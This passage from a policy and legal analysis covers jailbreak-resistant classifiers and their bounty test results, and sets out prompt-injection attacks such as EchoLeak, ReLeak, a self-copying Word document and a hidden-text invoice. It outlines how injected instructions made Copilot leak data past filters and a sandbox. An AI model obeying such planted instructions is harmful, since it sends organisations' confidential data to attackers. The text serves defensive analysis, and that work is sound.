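Anyone with suitable hardware can download an open-weight model and run it privately, so the developer has no prompts to monitor and no account to suspend. The developer can attach a licence with an acceptable-use policy, but it will normally learn of a violation only if the user publishes the results or someone else reports them.

This was a common arrangement in Stanford CRFM's sample, where 12 of the 30 developers openly released the weights of their main models. One of them, the image-generator company Stability AI, which is also a defendant in the class action that expanded in July, listed more than 45 prohibited uses in its licence. The Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi had a much shorter list for its Falcon 180B model, but also forbade users to offer the model to others as an online service.

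Henderson and Lemley's objections are strongest here. If nobody owns a copyright in the weights, the developer may have nothing to license, and ending the licence would not make further use an infringement. A contract might still bind the person who clicked "accept" before downloading, but that person can pass the file to someone who never accepted it. The developer would then have neither a copyright claim nor a contract claim against the new user, even if it could identify them.

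Technical safeguards are also weaker once a model's weights are public. Users can retrain the model to remove its safety training, and they can leave out any separate filter. Henderson and Lemley note that people have regularly modified open image generators to make nonconsensual sexual images. Researchers are working on models that are harder to modify in this way, but they had no reliable method when Henderson and Lemley wrote.

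Stanford CRFM reported in 2024 that the restrictions in Responsible AI Licenses, a common family of licences, had not been tested in court and that few people were paid to enforce them. A licence can still influence people who want to follow the rules. A company with lawyers may refrain from a forbidden use to avoid a dispute, without the developer having to monitor the company. A licence does much less to restrain someone who already intends to commit a crime.

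Public authorities can act where licensors do not. In August 2024 the San Francisco City Attorney sued the operators of several websites that made nonconsensual sexual images, under California's law against unfair business practices. The case did not depend on whether the operators had accepted a model's licence. Investigators can also find websites that sell such a service more easily than someone running the same model at home, because the websites have customers and payment systems.

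The new European ban could affect the developers as well. The AI Act exempts many open-source systems from its rules, but not from its prohibitions. A developer that releases an image system in Europe may therefore need reasonable safety measures, even though it cannot monitor the people who download the system. It could remove sexual images from the training data. This would make the model less able to produce them, but a user might retrain it with new pictures. Regulators will have to decide whether a measure that users can undo is reasonable.

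## Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers: prevention measured against jailbreaks

A company that runs its model on its own servers can add filters that users cannot remove. Anthropic calls its filters Constitutional Classifiers. It first built them to stop its Claude models from helping anyone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and it has offered hundreds of people money to get past them. The results are good evidence of how well a guardrail can resist jailbreaks.

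### How the filters work

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe the first version. A classifier in this sense is a language model that researchers have trained further to score text for harmfulness. They build one in four steps:

1. They write a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language about what the model may and may not help with. The rules permit explanations of school chemistry, for example, but not instructions for purifying restricted chemicals.
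2. They have a model without safety training write questions on the topics in the rules, along with harmful and harmless answers.
3. They multiply these examples by translating them, rewording them and recasting them in the style of known jailbreaks. They also have a model invent new attacks.
4. They train the classifiers on all of this, adding ordinary harmless questions so that the classifiers learn to let those through.

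The constitution is much like an acceptable-use policy for a single subject, written in enough detail to train software. If a new danger appears, the researchers can add a rule, generate more examples and retrain.

The first version had two classifiers. An input filter checked the user's prompt, and an output filter checked the answer while the model was writing it. After each token, the output filter estimated the probability that the complete answer would be harmful. If the estimate exceeded a threshold, the system stopped the answer.

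When the filter stops an answer, the user has already read the text before that point, so the filter has to recognise a harmful answer early. It also cannot resume an answer it has stopped. Sharma and colleagues therefore trained it increasingly on the highest estimate so far, max(p₁, …, pₖ), instead of the latest, pₖ. This way, a harmless ending can't cancel an earlier alarm in training, just as it can't in real use.

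### The 2025 tests

The researchers mainly wanted to prevent universal jailbreaks, which they define as ways of prompting that reliably get past the safeguards on the vast majority of questions in a field and produce detailed, specific harmful information. Someone without scientific training would need help with many steps to make a weapon and could not tell a wrong answer from a right one, so getting past the safeguards once would not help them much.

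Anthropic ran its first test through HackerOne, inviting 405 people from 800 applicants. About 183 actively participated, spending more than 3,000 hours over two months. They tried to get the model to answer ten forbidden questions and could earn up to $15,000. An answer counted if it contained at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give.

None of their 113 reports answered all ten questions. Under a stricter standard, which required about as much detail as the unguarded model gave, the most successful tester answered six questions across all their reports. One report seemed to have found a universal jailbreak, but an error in the code around the classifier had let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier triggered.

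Sharma and colleagues used a simple model to estimate what this would mean for a real weapon. They assumed that an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step and otherwise gets partial information. With ten independent steps, the chance of getting a detailed answer at every step is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. Real steps vary in difficulty, and an attacker can ask again or look elsewhere, so the figure only illustrates why partial success is much less useful than a universal jailbreak.

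The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website. A filter can stop more jailbreaks by refusing more requests, so the share it stops means little without its rate of false refusals.

An improved version was much more practical. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post announcing the research, reports a test with 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak prompts about chemical weapons. The filters cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. They raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations, though refusals rose more for questions about chemistry. The filters also required 23.7% more computation.

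When Sharma and colleagues replayed a sample of the human testers' prompts against Claude with its safety training but no filters, only about 14% succeeded, so the 86% is not a general measure of how weak that training was. With both filters, 0.5% succeeded. These figures are probably lower because the human testers had often reworded the questions until the answers were barely harmful.

In February 2025 Anthropic opened a demonstration version to the public for a week and challenged people to make it answer eight questions about chemical weapons, one per level. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* gives the prizes as $10,000 for the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on the challenge. Nobody passed every level in the first five days,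 but four people did in the last two days. Anthropic judged one of their methods to be universal and another to be borderline universal. It paid the four winners $55,000 in total.

The challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, which a real attacker could learn only by trying the instructions out. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, whereas in normal operation it could fix a weakness once somebody found it. But a real attacker can take longer than a week and may have far more at stake than a prize. The $55,000 in prizes comes to about $15 per hour of participants' time.

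### A much cheaper version

Each of the original filters checked only part of the conversation. Attackers exploited this, because an answer that looked innocent alone could be harmful when read with its question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) replaced both filters with a single "exchange classifier" that checks the answer in the context of the question. It worked better but cost about 50% more to run.

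Constitutional Classifiers++ reduces compute by screening exchanges in two stages. The first stage uses little compute and checks every exchange, passing only suspicious ones to a classifier that uses more. The first stage can raise many false alarms because it never refuses a request itself.

In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe, the same kind of tool that Ye and colleagues used to study role confusion. While Claude writes, it produces long lists of numbers inside the model. The probe turns these into a probability with one weighted sum:

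p = σ(w · a + b),

where a is the list of numbers, w and b are values learned in training, and σ converts the sum into a number between 0 and 1. Claude has to compute a anyway, so the probe costs almost nothing. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that, for one openly available model, a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A small separate classifier would need about 8 billion.

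A probe has to score unfinished text, but each of its training examples has one label for the whole exchange. Many harmful exchanges begin harmlessly, so ordinary training would teach the probe to score harmless openings too high. Cunningham and colleagues instead gave the most weight to the places the probe scored as most likely to be harmful. They also averaged its scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word wouldn't trigger it.

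On real traffic, the probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage, which combined both scores:

z = 0.55 × z(probe) + 0.45 × z(classifier).

The combination beat either part alone because the two tended to make different mistakes.

Cunningham and colleagues tested four designs with human attackers. They counted a high-risk vulnerability whenever one attack got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight questions.

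| Design | Computing cost (original design = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The clearest result is that the filters now need less computation. Anthropic says the final version adds roughly 1%, so the extra computation is no longer much of a reason to leave such filters out.

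The newer design refused 0.05% of traffic, about a third less than the 0.073% refused by Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older design. Anthropic describes an 87% drop because it compares the 0.05% with the 0.38% in the 2025 paper.

The evidence that the final version is harder to beat is encouraging but weak. If it were no better than the original design, testers would find 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 attempts, and about 12% of the time they would find one or none by chance. The prizes and questions also changed between tests, so the table does not compare the designs under identical conditions.

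No tester found a universal jailbreak for the final version in an estimated 1,736 hours, but that doesn't prove that none exists. If testers found universal jailbreaks at a steady rate, finding none in that time would still be consistent with an average of one about every 580 hours. Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage design without the probe either, but outside experts later found one, with substantial effort and automated tools.

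### What a jailbreak costs now

The UK government's AI Security Institute measures robustness by how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. Finding a universal jailbreak for questions about biological misuse took 10 minutes on the first system and more than seven hours on the second. By then, the institute's experts had found a universal jailbreak in every system they had tested.

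The 40-fold difference arose partly because the experts only had to find and apply an already public weakness on the first system, but had to invent a new attack on the second. A jailbreak is a piece of text or a method, so once someone has published it, others can copy it for free. The seven hours therefore apply to the first attacker, and later ones need much less time until the provider fixes the weakness.

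Making jailbreaks harder is still useful. The deterrence inequality subtracts the attacker's effort from the gain, so some attacks stop being worthwhile even if nobody ever punishes them. The institute expects a novice to need far longer than its experts did. Seven hours of expert work might deter someone with a passing interest, but it would be a minor obstacle for a government or a well-funded criminal group.

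More recent results are mixed. The Decoder reported that the institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem kept the institute from checking the final version. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes the institute's team using an algorithm to send another system thousands of prompts until it complied.

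Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, calls jailbreaking its cyber safeguards "extremely difficult, though not impossible". The two products are the same model, but Fable, the public one, has stricter filters. Anthropic judges that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, so a failure of the filters could do more harm than it could have in 2025.

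Hours of effort also don't measure how much an attacker gains from a jailbreak, and a dispute in June 2026 showed why that matters. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reported that a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 shortly after its launch, but Anthropic denied that it was a real jailbreak. Separately, Amazon researchers got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same demonstration.

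Anthropic has since proposed a severity scale for cyber jailbreaks, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Anthropic scores each jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easy it is to turn into an attack, and how easy it is to find. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets the lowest rating, whatever its other scores.

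For example, a jailbreak that got a model to discover the Log4Shell software flaw would have been severe in December 2021, before other tools could find it. Today it would rate zero, because every scanner detects the flaw. Rating jailbreaks this way makes sense as a measure of harm, but it also gives a provider more room to call an embarrassing failure minor. Outside testers such as the UK institute are a useful check on that.

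### From weapons to everything else

A low failure rate on weapons questions does not carry over to every use a provider forbids, because the filters detect the subjects in their constitution and each new subject needs its own rules, examples and tests. The UK AI Security Institute found that the same model was often much easier to jailbreak for other kinds of misuse than for biological misuse, and some malicious requests needed no jailbreak.

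More capable models are not automatically safer, either. The institute found almost no relationship between models' scores on a hard science test and their resistance to attack in a public competition (R² = 0.097, meaning the scores accounted for about a tenth of the variation in resistance). It attributes the differences in resistance mainly to how much work companies put into their defences.

Requests about biological and chemical weapons are also relatively easy to filter, because few people have an innocent reason to ask for detailed production steps. In computer security, defenders and attackers often ask for the same thing. Anthropic now uses a probe and a classifier for cyber requests too, and has had to decide which side gains more from each kind of help. Fable 5.1 will look for flaws in source code, which defenders usually have, but not in compiled programs, which attackers are more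 likely to be working from.

Anthropic also blocks many requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin. On most interfaces, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers them instead. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's early figure that more than 95% of Fable sessions never switched to the older model. Up to one session in twenty may therefore have switched, whereas the weapons filters refused one request in 2,000. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because a session can contain many requests and the Fable figure covers biology as well as cyber requests. But the gap is wide enough to suggest that filtering cyber requests inconveniences honest users much more than the weapons filters do.

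These filters do not cover some other forbidden uses at all. For example, Anthropic's cyber classifiers do not cover fraud and scams that involve no malware. A provider can forbid fraud with one sentence in an acceptable-use policy, but to prevent it, the provider has to build and test a safeguard. Contracts will probably always cover more kinds of misuse than filters do, but less reliably.

### Where the contract helps the filters

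The tests themselves depended on the contract, because Anthropic's policy requires testers to have authorisation, which a bounty programme gives them on stated terms. The programme also pays people to report jailbreaks they might otherwise publish or use. Anthropic opened another HackerOne programme in 2026 for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5.

A company that pays for testing also chooses the questions and decides what counts as success, so bounties don't replace the independent research that Longpre and colleagues wanted to protect.

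The contract also helps with monitoring. thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review of that model's system card, notes that Fable users must let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days. Anthropic can search those records for patterns of misuse.

Suspending accounts could make the filters considerably more effective than the tests suggest. The testers made 198,000 attempts on the final version, and the test included no measures to stop repeated attempts. A customer who tried this often would be easy to notice, and Anthropic has said it could investigate users who repeatedly set off the classifiers. Closing their accounts would reduce the number of attempts, as in the earlier calculation.

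Counting alarms could also implicate innocent users, because false alarms don't fall at random. If they did, and the filters refused 0.05% of harmless requests, a user who sent 1,000 harmless requests would have only about one chance in 6,000 of setting off five alarms. But a chemist who asks about chemicals all day could set off five innocently. Anthropic would have to look at what the user had asked before closing the account, which takes more work than counting.

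Checking identities can help the chemist. Anthropic offers Mythos 5.1, with looser safeguards, to people and organisations it has vetted. Its Life Sciences Verification Program relaxes the biology filters, and in September it planned to offer the same for security work through a Cyber Verification Program. A filter can't determine from a request alone whether the sender is authorised to test a particular computer system, but Anthropic can ask for evidence during vetting. Vetting also identifies whom Anthropic can hold to the contract.

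Vetted access may also qualify as an access control under section 1201, but an approved customer's credentials can be stolen, like Microsoft's API keys, and whoever steals them gets the looser safeguards.

Identity checks are also hard to introduce quickly. On 12 June 2026, after the government learned of the Amazon findings, the United States placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic could not enforce this rule because it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, including honest customers. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also flagged harmless coding requests more often.

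Even a perfect identity check would not reveal who wrote a file that the account holder uploads. Filters trained to recognise dangerous subjects may not help either, because an instruction to forward somebody's private files need not mention one. Stopping such an instruction takes other defences, such as limiting what a deceived model can do.

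## EchoLeak and other attacks carried by documents and emails

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant built into Outlook, Word, Teams and other office programs. The flaw, which they named EchoLeak, let an attacker get confidential data out of an organisation by emailing one of its employees. The employee did not have to open the email, and it mentioned no weapon or other subject that a content filter would look for. The attacker did not need a Copilot account, so Copilot's terms of service might never have applied to them.

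### How EchoLeak worked

Copilot answers questions by searching the user's emails and files for relevant passages and adding them to its prompt. An outsider's email can therefore end up in the same sequence of tokens as the company's internal documents. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, describe the attack in roughly these steps:

1. The attacker sends an employee an email containing instructions for Copilot, worded like ordinary business correspondence.
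2. The employee later asks Copilot a question about work, and Copilot retrieves the email along with internal material.
3. Copilot follows the instructions and writes confidential details into the web address of an image in its answer.
4. The employee's program loads the image automatically, which sends the details to the attacker.

Microsoft had anticipated much of the EchoLeak attack. A classifier checked incoming content for injected instructions, a filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers, and a browser setting blocked images from sites Microsoft had not approved. The researchers found a gap in each. For example, they got around the browser setting by routing the image request through one of Microsoft's approved services.

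Several imperfect defences usually protect better than one, but the extra defences help much less if an attacker can work on defeating each one separately. Anyone can buy a Copilot subscription and practise attacks on it without the intended victim seeing the failed attempts.

*Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) calls the technique an "LLM Scope Violation" because text from outside the organisation caused the model to use data that only insiders should be able to access. "Zero-click" means the victim does not have to click anything. *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) reports that EchoLeak was the first known zero-click attack on an AI agent.

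Other parts of the attack were familiar. Simon Willison (2025), commenting on Ravia's post, wrote that a dozen products had already had similar flaws. Copilot was one of them. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a flaw that a researcher found in February 2024, which let an email make Copilot collect data from the user's inbox and hide it in a link that the user still had to click. Microsoft fixed that flaw in July 2024, six months before Aim Security found a way to attack Copilot without a click.

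### Severity, repairs and harm

EchoLeak is listed in the public catalogue of software flaws as CVE-2025-32711. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists its severity as critical, at 9.3 out of 10. The US National Vulnerability Database rated it high, at 7.5, according to Aqua Security's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025). The US score is based only on the loss of confidentiality, under the assumption that the flaw affects only the vulnerable product. That assumption is debatable, since Copilot could retrieve data from the other Microsoft services connected to it.

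Microsoft deployed a fix on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install. Microsoft and Aim Security disclosed the flaw on 11 June. Reddy and Gujral report that Microsoft also began removing certain links and images from outside content before Copilot read it. According to SOC Prime's *CVE-2025-32711 Vulnerability*, customers could stop Copilot from reading external emails or emails labelled as sensitive, but this would make Copilot less useful.

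Nobody seems to have been harmed. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reported that, according to Microsoft, no attacker had exploited the flaw. This is fairly good evidence, because Microsoft runs the service and could check its own records. Victims would have had little to report, though, since the demonstration email also instructed Copilot not to mention the email.

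### ReLeak

Cato Networks bought Aim Security in September 2025. On 3 December 2026 the same team published three more zero-click attacks on Copilot, which *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) presents as a sequel to EchoLeak. Like EchoLeak, all three began with an email that the victim did not have to open.

*An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) explains how the data got out. In one attack, Microsoft's Bing search service fetched an image whose address contained the data. In another, Copilot saved a document with the data in a link, and Microsoft's background software later followed the link. The most serious attack, which Microsoft rated critical with a score of 8.6, used Copilot's ability to run code. The code was supposed to have no network access, but the researchers found a way around the restriction.

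Cato reported the flaws in July and August, and Microsoft fixed the last of them on 15 November. Cato says that it knows of no affected customers and that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. Cato has an interest in saying so because it sells AI security products, but three working attacks support its view. Microsoft's repairs had blocked particular ways of getting data out, and Copilot had since gained new abilities that created others. Copilot still could not reliably distinguish an outsider's text from a legitimate instruction.

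### A Word document that spreads the attack

In EchoLeak and ReLeak, the attacker got Copilot to read the email, whereas a flaw published in July 2026 relies on the user choosing a poisoned document as source material. Håkon Måløy's post *Context Collapse, Part 3* (En Klype Salt, 2026) describes an employee who downloads a market analysis and asks Copilot in Word to use it in a financial report. Hidden instructions in the analysis make Copilot change figures in the report and copy the same instructions into it. When a colleague later uses the report as a source, the attack repeats without the original file.

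Måløy reported the flaw to Microsoft on 6 March, and Microsoft confirmed it that month. A redesigned editing feature stopped the original attack in April, but Måløy got a reworded version to work on the day he verified the fix. In July, Microsoft upgraded the underlying model to GPT-5.5. A day later, Måløy reproduced the attack on the newer GPT-5.6. After 144 days of coordination with Microsoft, he published his findings because he thought users needed to know about a risk that Microsoft had not managed to remove. He left out the text of the attack.

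This kind of copying makes the attacker harder to find. After the first copy, the file carrying the attack is a genuine report by an honest employee, with that employee's name on it. Investigators would have to trace the text back through every document Copilot had used, some of which may no longer exist.

Other products have had similar flaws. The Hacker News' *Amazon Kiro Prompt Injection Can Exfiltrate Sensitive Data Through Kiro Powers* (2026) describes one in Amazon's coding tool Kiro that could leak data after a user opened a project containing hostile content and sent the agent a message.

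Researchers found all of these flaws, but criminals are interested too. In *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, Underhill (2026) reported in August that they were developing tools for attacking AI agents this way. Khanna, in *Ignore Prior Instructions*, cites hostile text that security companies have found on real websites, including instructions to make a $5,000 PayPal payment and to delete backups. Such text is evidence of attempted attacks, but it does not establish that any agent followed the instructions.

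### The supplier's invoice

Suppose an employee uploads a supplier's invoice to an AI assistant and asks it to check the total. The invoice contains white text on a white background, instructing the assistant to email the company's contracts with other suppliers to an outside address. The assistant can read the shared drive and send email, so it sends the contracts. The employer bought the assistant under a business agreement that forbids bypassing safeguards, and its staff must follow the same rule.

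| Party | Terms accepted | Breach | Can be identified? | Could have prevented the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | The employer's rules, including the provider's usage policy | None knowingly | Yes, from the account | Hardly, as the text was invisible |
| Employer | The provider's business agreement and the supply contract | None, unless it had agreed to restrict the assistant | Yes | Partly, by limiting the assistant's access to files and email |
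| Provider | The business agreement | None, unless it had promised to stop such attacks | Yes | Partly, by making the assistant harder to deceive or asking before it sends files |
| Author of the invoice | The supply contract, if the author is the supplier, but no agreement with the provider for this use | Probably the supply contract | Usually, if it is the supplier; often not, if it is an impostor | Yes, by leaving the text out |

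The provider's rule against bypassing safeguards therefore applies to the employee and the employer, and to neither the supplier nor an impostor.

An employee who read the invoice carefully would still have missed the instruction. Ordinary antivirus software doesn't detect hidden prompts either, according to SecurityWeek. Bush and Gray (2026), in *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks*, suggest comparing the visible page with the text that software extracts from the file. An employer could automate that comparison for every incoming invoice, although some hidden text is legitimate, such as the text layer that makes a scanned page searchable.

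The employer and the provider had more control over the outcome. Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the dangerous combination of access to private data, exposure to hostile text, and a way to send data out. An assistant that checks invoices has to read text from outsiders, but it doesn't need to read other suppliers' contracts or send email. Removing either ability would have prevented this theft, even if the assistant had tried to follow every malicious instruction in the invoice. Defences such as CaMeL are also based on limiting what a manipulated assistant can do.

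### When the victim looks like the attacker

The provider's records would show the employee's account submitting text that tried to override the assistant's instructions. Several providers' terms forbid prompt injection by name, and a classifier trained to recognise it might well flag the text. If the provider acted on the text alone, it would suspend the employee, who was the victim of the attack.

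Suppose an attacker sends the same invoice to 1,000 companies and employees at 300 of them upload it. The provider would see 300 accounts submitting forbidden text, none of them the attacker's. Suspending those accounts would punish only victims and could also cut off their employers. Suspending the Azure customers whose keys the Storm-2139 group had stolen would have had a similar effect.

The provider could usually avoid this mistake by looking at more than the text. If the same instruction arrives in files from hundreds of unrelated companies, the account holders almost certainly didn't write it. A single case is harder to judge because, although an instruction in an uploaded file is more likely than a typed one to come from a third party, a jailbreaker can also put a prompt in a file, and would do so more often if providers always excused it. The user's request helps to distinguish the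 two, because someone who asks for a total has no obvious reason to want an email sent to a stranger.

The word "intentionally" in Anthropic's clause protects the employee only if Anthropic investigates before it acts. A provider without that word in its terms could easily add it. None of the published accounts of EchoLeak, ReLeak or the Word flaw mentions a provider suspending a victim. So far, such a suspension is only a risk created by the wording of the terms and by automated enforcement.

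### American computer-misuse law

Khanna, an undergraduate at Cornell when the article appeared, argues that a hidden instruction may fall outside the main offence in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which requires unauthorised access. The attacker only writes a document, and the assistant has permission to open the files. Under the gates-up-or-down test from *Van Buren*, nobody has bypassed a restriction on access.

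The wording does have the gap this argument relies on, but the argument probably gives too much weight to the assistant's permission. Section 2(b) of the federal criminal code punishes anyone who wilfully causes an act that would be a crime if they had done it themselves. The supplier had no right to open the other contracts on the employer's drive. A prosecutor could argue that the supplier caused the assistant to open them, and that the software's lack of criminal intent is irrelevant. The provision applies only to crimes, so an employer suing for damages would need another way to attribute the access to the supplier.

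*When Manipulating AI Is a Crime* (Kilovaty, 2024) reaches a more general conclusion about prompt injection by comparing it to SQL injection, which legal scholars already regard as unauthorised access. Kilovaty was writing about users who prompt a chatbot to produce forbidden content. The invoice's author is more like an SQL attacker than those users are, because both want existing data that belongs to someone else. However, the comparison fits the invoice less well in how the attack is delivered, since an SQL attacker sends the command straight to the victim's server, whereas an employee uploads the invoice.

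Kilovaty also acknowledges the legal scholar Orin Kerr's distinction between a real barrier and a "speed bump", which leaves it unclear whether a weak guardrail counts as a real barrier. This matters less in the invoice case, because a prosecutor can point to the login that keeps the supplier out of the employer's files and doesn't have to rely on the model's safety training.

A separate offence does not depend on access. It covers anyone who knowingly causes the transmission of "a program, information, code, or command" and thereby intentionally causes damage without authorisation. Khanna doubts whether ordinary language qualifies, but an instruction in an email seems to be at least "information". Damage is harder to establish, because the statute defines it as harm to the integrity or availability of data or systems, and copying a contract leaves the original intact. Changing the figures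 in a financial report, as in the Word attack, or deleting backups would fit the offence much better.

### British computer-misuse law

The UK's *Computer Misuse Act 1990* is easier to apply. A person commits the basic offence by causing a computer to perform "any function" with intent to access data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. The person who wrote the invoice does not have to touch the employer's computer, and the attack does not have to succeed. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or five if the person intended to commit a more serious crime such as theft.

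One older case could help the defence. The Crown Prosecution Service's guidance for prosecutors in England and Wales, *Computer Misuse Act*, describes two police officers who asked a computer operator to look up information for private reasons. The courts held that the officers had not committed the basic offence. The House of Lords later suggested that this was because they had only asked someone else to use the computer, and the operator had authority to answer such requests. Whoever wrote the invoice could argue that they, too, only asked an authorised assistant to fetch files.

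The comparison is weak because police officers were entitled to send the operator requests in proper form, but the employer never gave its suppliers any right to make requests of its assistant. The author also hid the request, which is good evidence that they knew the employer would not have allowed it.

The Act has two further offences that fit poisoned documents. One covers unauthorised acts intended to impair a computer's operation or the reliability of its data, expressly including "causing an act to be done", and carries a sentence of up to ten years in prison. It would cover the altered figures in the Word attack. The other covers making or supplying an "article" intended for use in computer misuse, and an article can be electronic data. The invoice itself could qualify, so a prosecutor might be able to bring a charge before an assistant had read it.

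British law can also apply to an author abroad if the targeted computer is in Britain, but arresting that person can be difficult, as it was with Storm-2139's developer in Iran.

### Fraud and the supply contract

Fraud law may be even simpler to apply to a dishonest invoice. According to the Crown Prosecution Service, prosecutors can treat phishing as fraud, and making or supplying articles for use in fraud carries up to ten years in prison. Under Britain's Fraud Act, a person can also make a false representation to a machine, with no human involved. A hidden instruction falsely presented as coming from the employer would be such a representation. An instruction simply to forward some files is less clearly false, although the invoice around it makes the document look like only a bill.

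In the United States, wire fraud covers schemes to obtain money or property by deception over electronic communications, and the Supreme Court has treated a business's confidential information as property. Bush and Gray add that the victim may have civil claims for trade-secret theft, fraud, unfair competition or unauthorised computer access. They think getting secrets out of an AI system by deception would probably count as improper means under trade-secret law.

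If the supplier wrote the instruction, the employer's best claim may be under the supply contract, because the employer knows who the supplier is and has suffered the loss itself. A confidentiality clause might already cover the stolen contracts. The employer could also add a clause that forbids hidden instructions in any file the supplier sends and lets the employer end the contract and withhold payment after a breach.

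A supply contract does not bind an impostor, and an honest supplier may deny responsibility if someone broke into its email account. The employer would then need evidence of who edited the file, and the supplier's duty would probably depend on how well it had protected its systems.

### Hidden text in court filings

As of early December 2026, there was no publicly known prosecution or civil damages judgment over indirect prompt injection. The closest decisions are court sanctions against people who hid instructions in their own filings.

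On 6 August 2026, Judge Walter Spader of the Connecticut Superior Court sanctioned the self-represented plaintiff in *Elliott v. New York Bariatric Group* because some of the filings contained tiny white text instructing any AI system that read them to agree with the plaintiff. Spader noticed the unusual white space while reading the documents on paper. According to Bush and Gray, the decision appears to be the first in America to sanction such an attack on a court.

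*Court Sanction for Plaintiff's Use of Prompt-Injection* (Berman, 2026) reports that the court did not use AI to review filings, so the hidden instructions affected no ruling. Spader held that the attempt itself was misconduct. He compared it to a private message to the judge, because the other side could not see or answer it. Connecticut's new rules on AI did not mention hidden instructions, so he relied on the court's general power to protect its proceedings.

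In May a Brazilian tribunal had fined two lawyers 10% of the value of their claim for a similar attempt and referred them for discipline. In both cases the court knew who had filed the document, and the author owed it duties of honesty. A supplier owes no such duties to a customer's AI provider, so the decisions are a better guide to what an employer can do under its own rules than to what a provider can do.

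The Connecticut case also provides some discouraging evidence about deterrence. The court had specifically warned the plaintiff about concealed text, but he hid more of it, including on the morning of the hearing, and called the later messages a joke. One unusual litigant's behavior is weak evidence of how suppliers with a business to protect would act. Still, instead of relying on another warning, Spader took away the plaintiff's right to file electronically and required paper, which removes white text more reliably than an order to stop writing it.

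### Where a prohibition could help

A prohibition is most likely to deter authors who can be identified and have something to lose. Suppose a supplier makes $100,000 a year in profit from a customer, and seeing the other suppliers' contracts would be worth $20,000 to it. By the earlier rule that a penalty deters if p × F > G, the threat of losing a year's profit is enough if the chance of discovery exceeds 20%. Once somebody finds hidden text in an invoice, the supplier named on it is the first suspect, so the chance of discovery depends mostly on whether anybody looks. The prohibition is therefore a more credible threat if the customer scans incoming files and says so in the supply contract.

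Ordinary businesses try to influence other people's AI assistants. PYMNTS's *How Hidden Prompts Are Influencing Enterprise AI Systems* reports that Microsoft found more than 50 hidden prompts in "Summarize with AI" buttons. These prompts can plant text in an assistant's memory and so affect its later recommendations. A company that puts such a button on its own website is easy to find and may see this as clever marketing. An explicit rule, with a penalty from a regulator or a trading partner, could persuade it to stop. A term in a chatbot's user agreement would have a less direct effect, unless the company also depended on the chatbot provider's services.

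Even an anonymous attacker usually has a contract with someone. An attacker needs somewhere to send stolen data, such as an email account or a rented server, and the companies that supply these have their own terms. A provider or victim that finds the destination can report it to the company, which can close the account without identifying its owner. If the company refuses, a court may order a seizure, as in Microsoft's case against Storm-2139. Closure or seizure can stop later thefts through the same address, but it doesn't recover data already sent there.

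The provider's terms may also apply earlier, if the attacker tests the attack on the product. Testing requires an account and leaves a record of failed attempts. The provider can suspend that account and may learn about the attack before any victim receives it. This works only if the provider recognises the testing as hostile, and it fails if the attacker tests on a different model or uses stolen credentials.

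Contracts can also require the people they do bind to take precautions. A provider could require business customers to limit which files an assistant can read, turn off outgoing email where they don't need it, and have a person approve unusual transfers. An employer could require the same of its staff. Such terms would not bind the author of the invoice, but they could limit what the author gained from it. The terms would be much easier to enforce if the provider made the safer settings the default.

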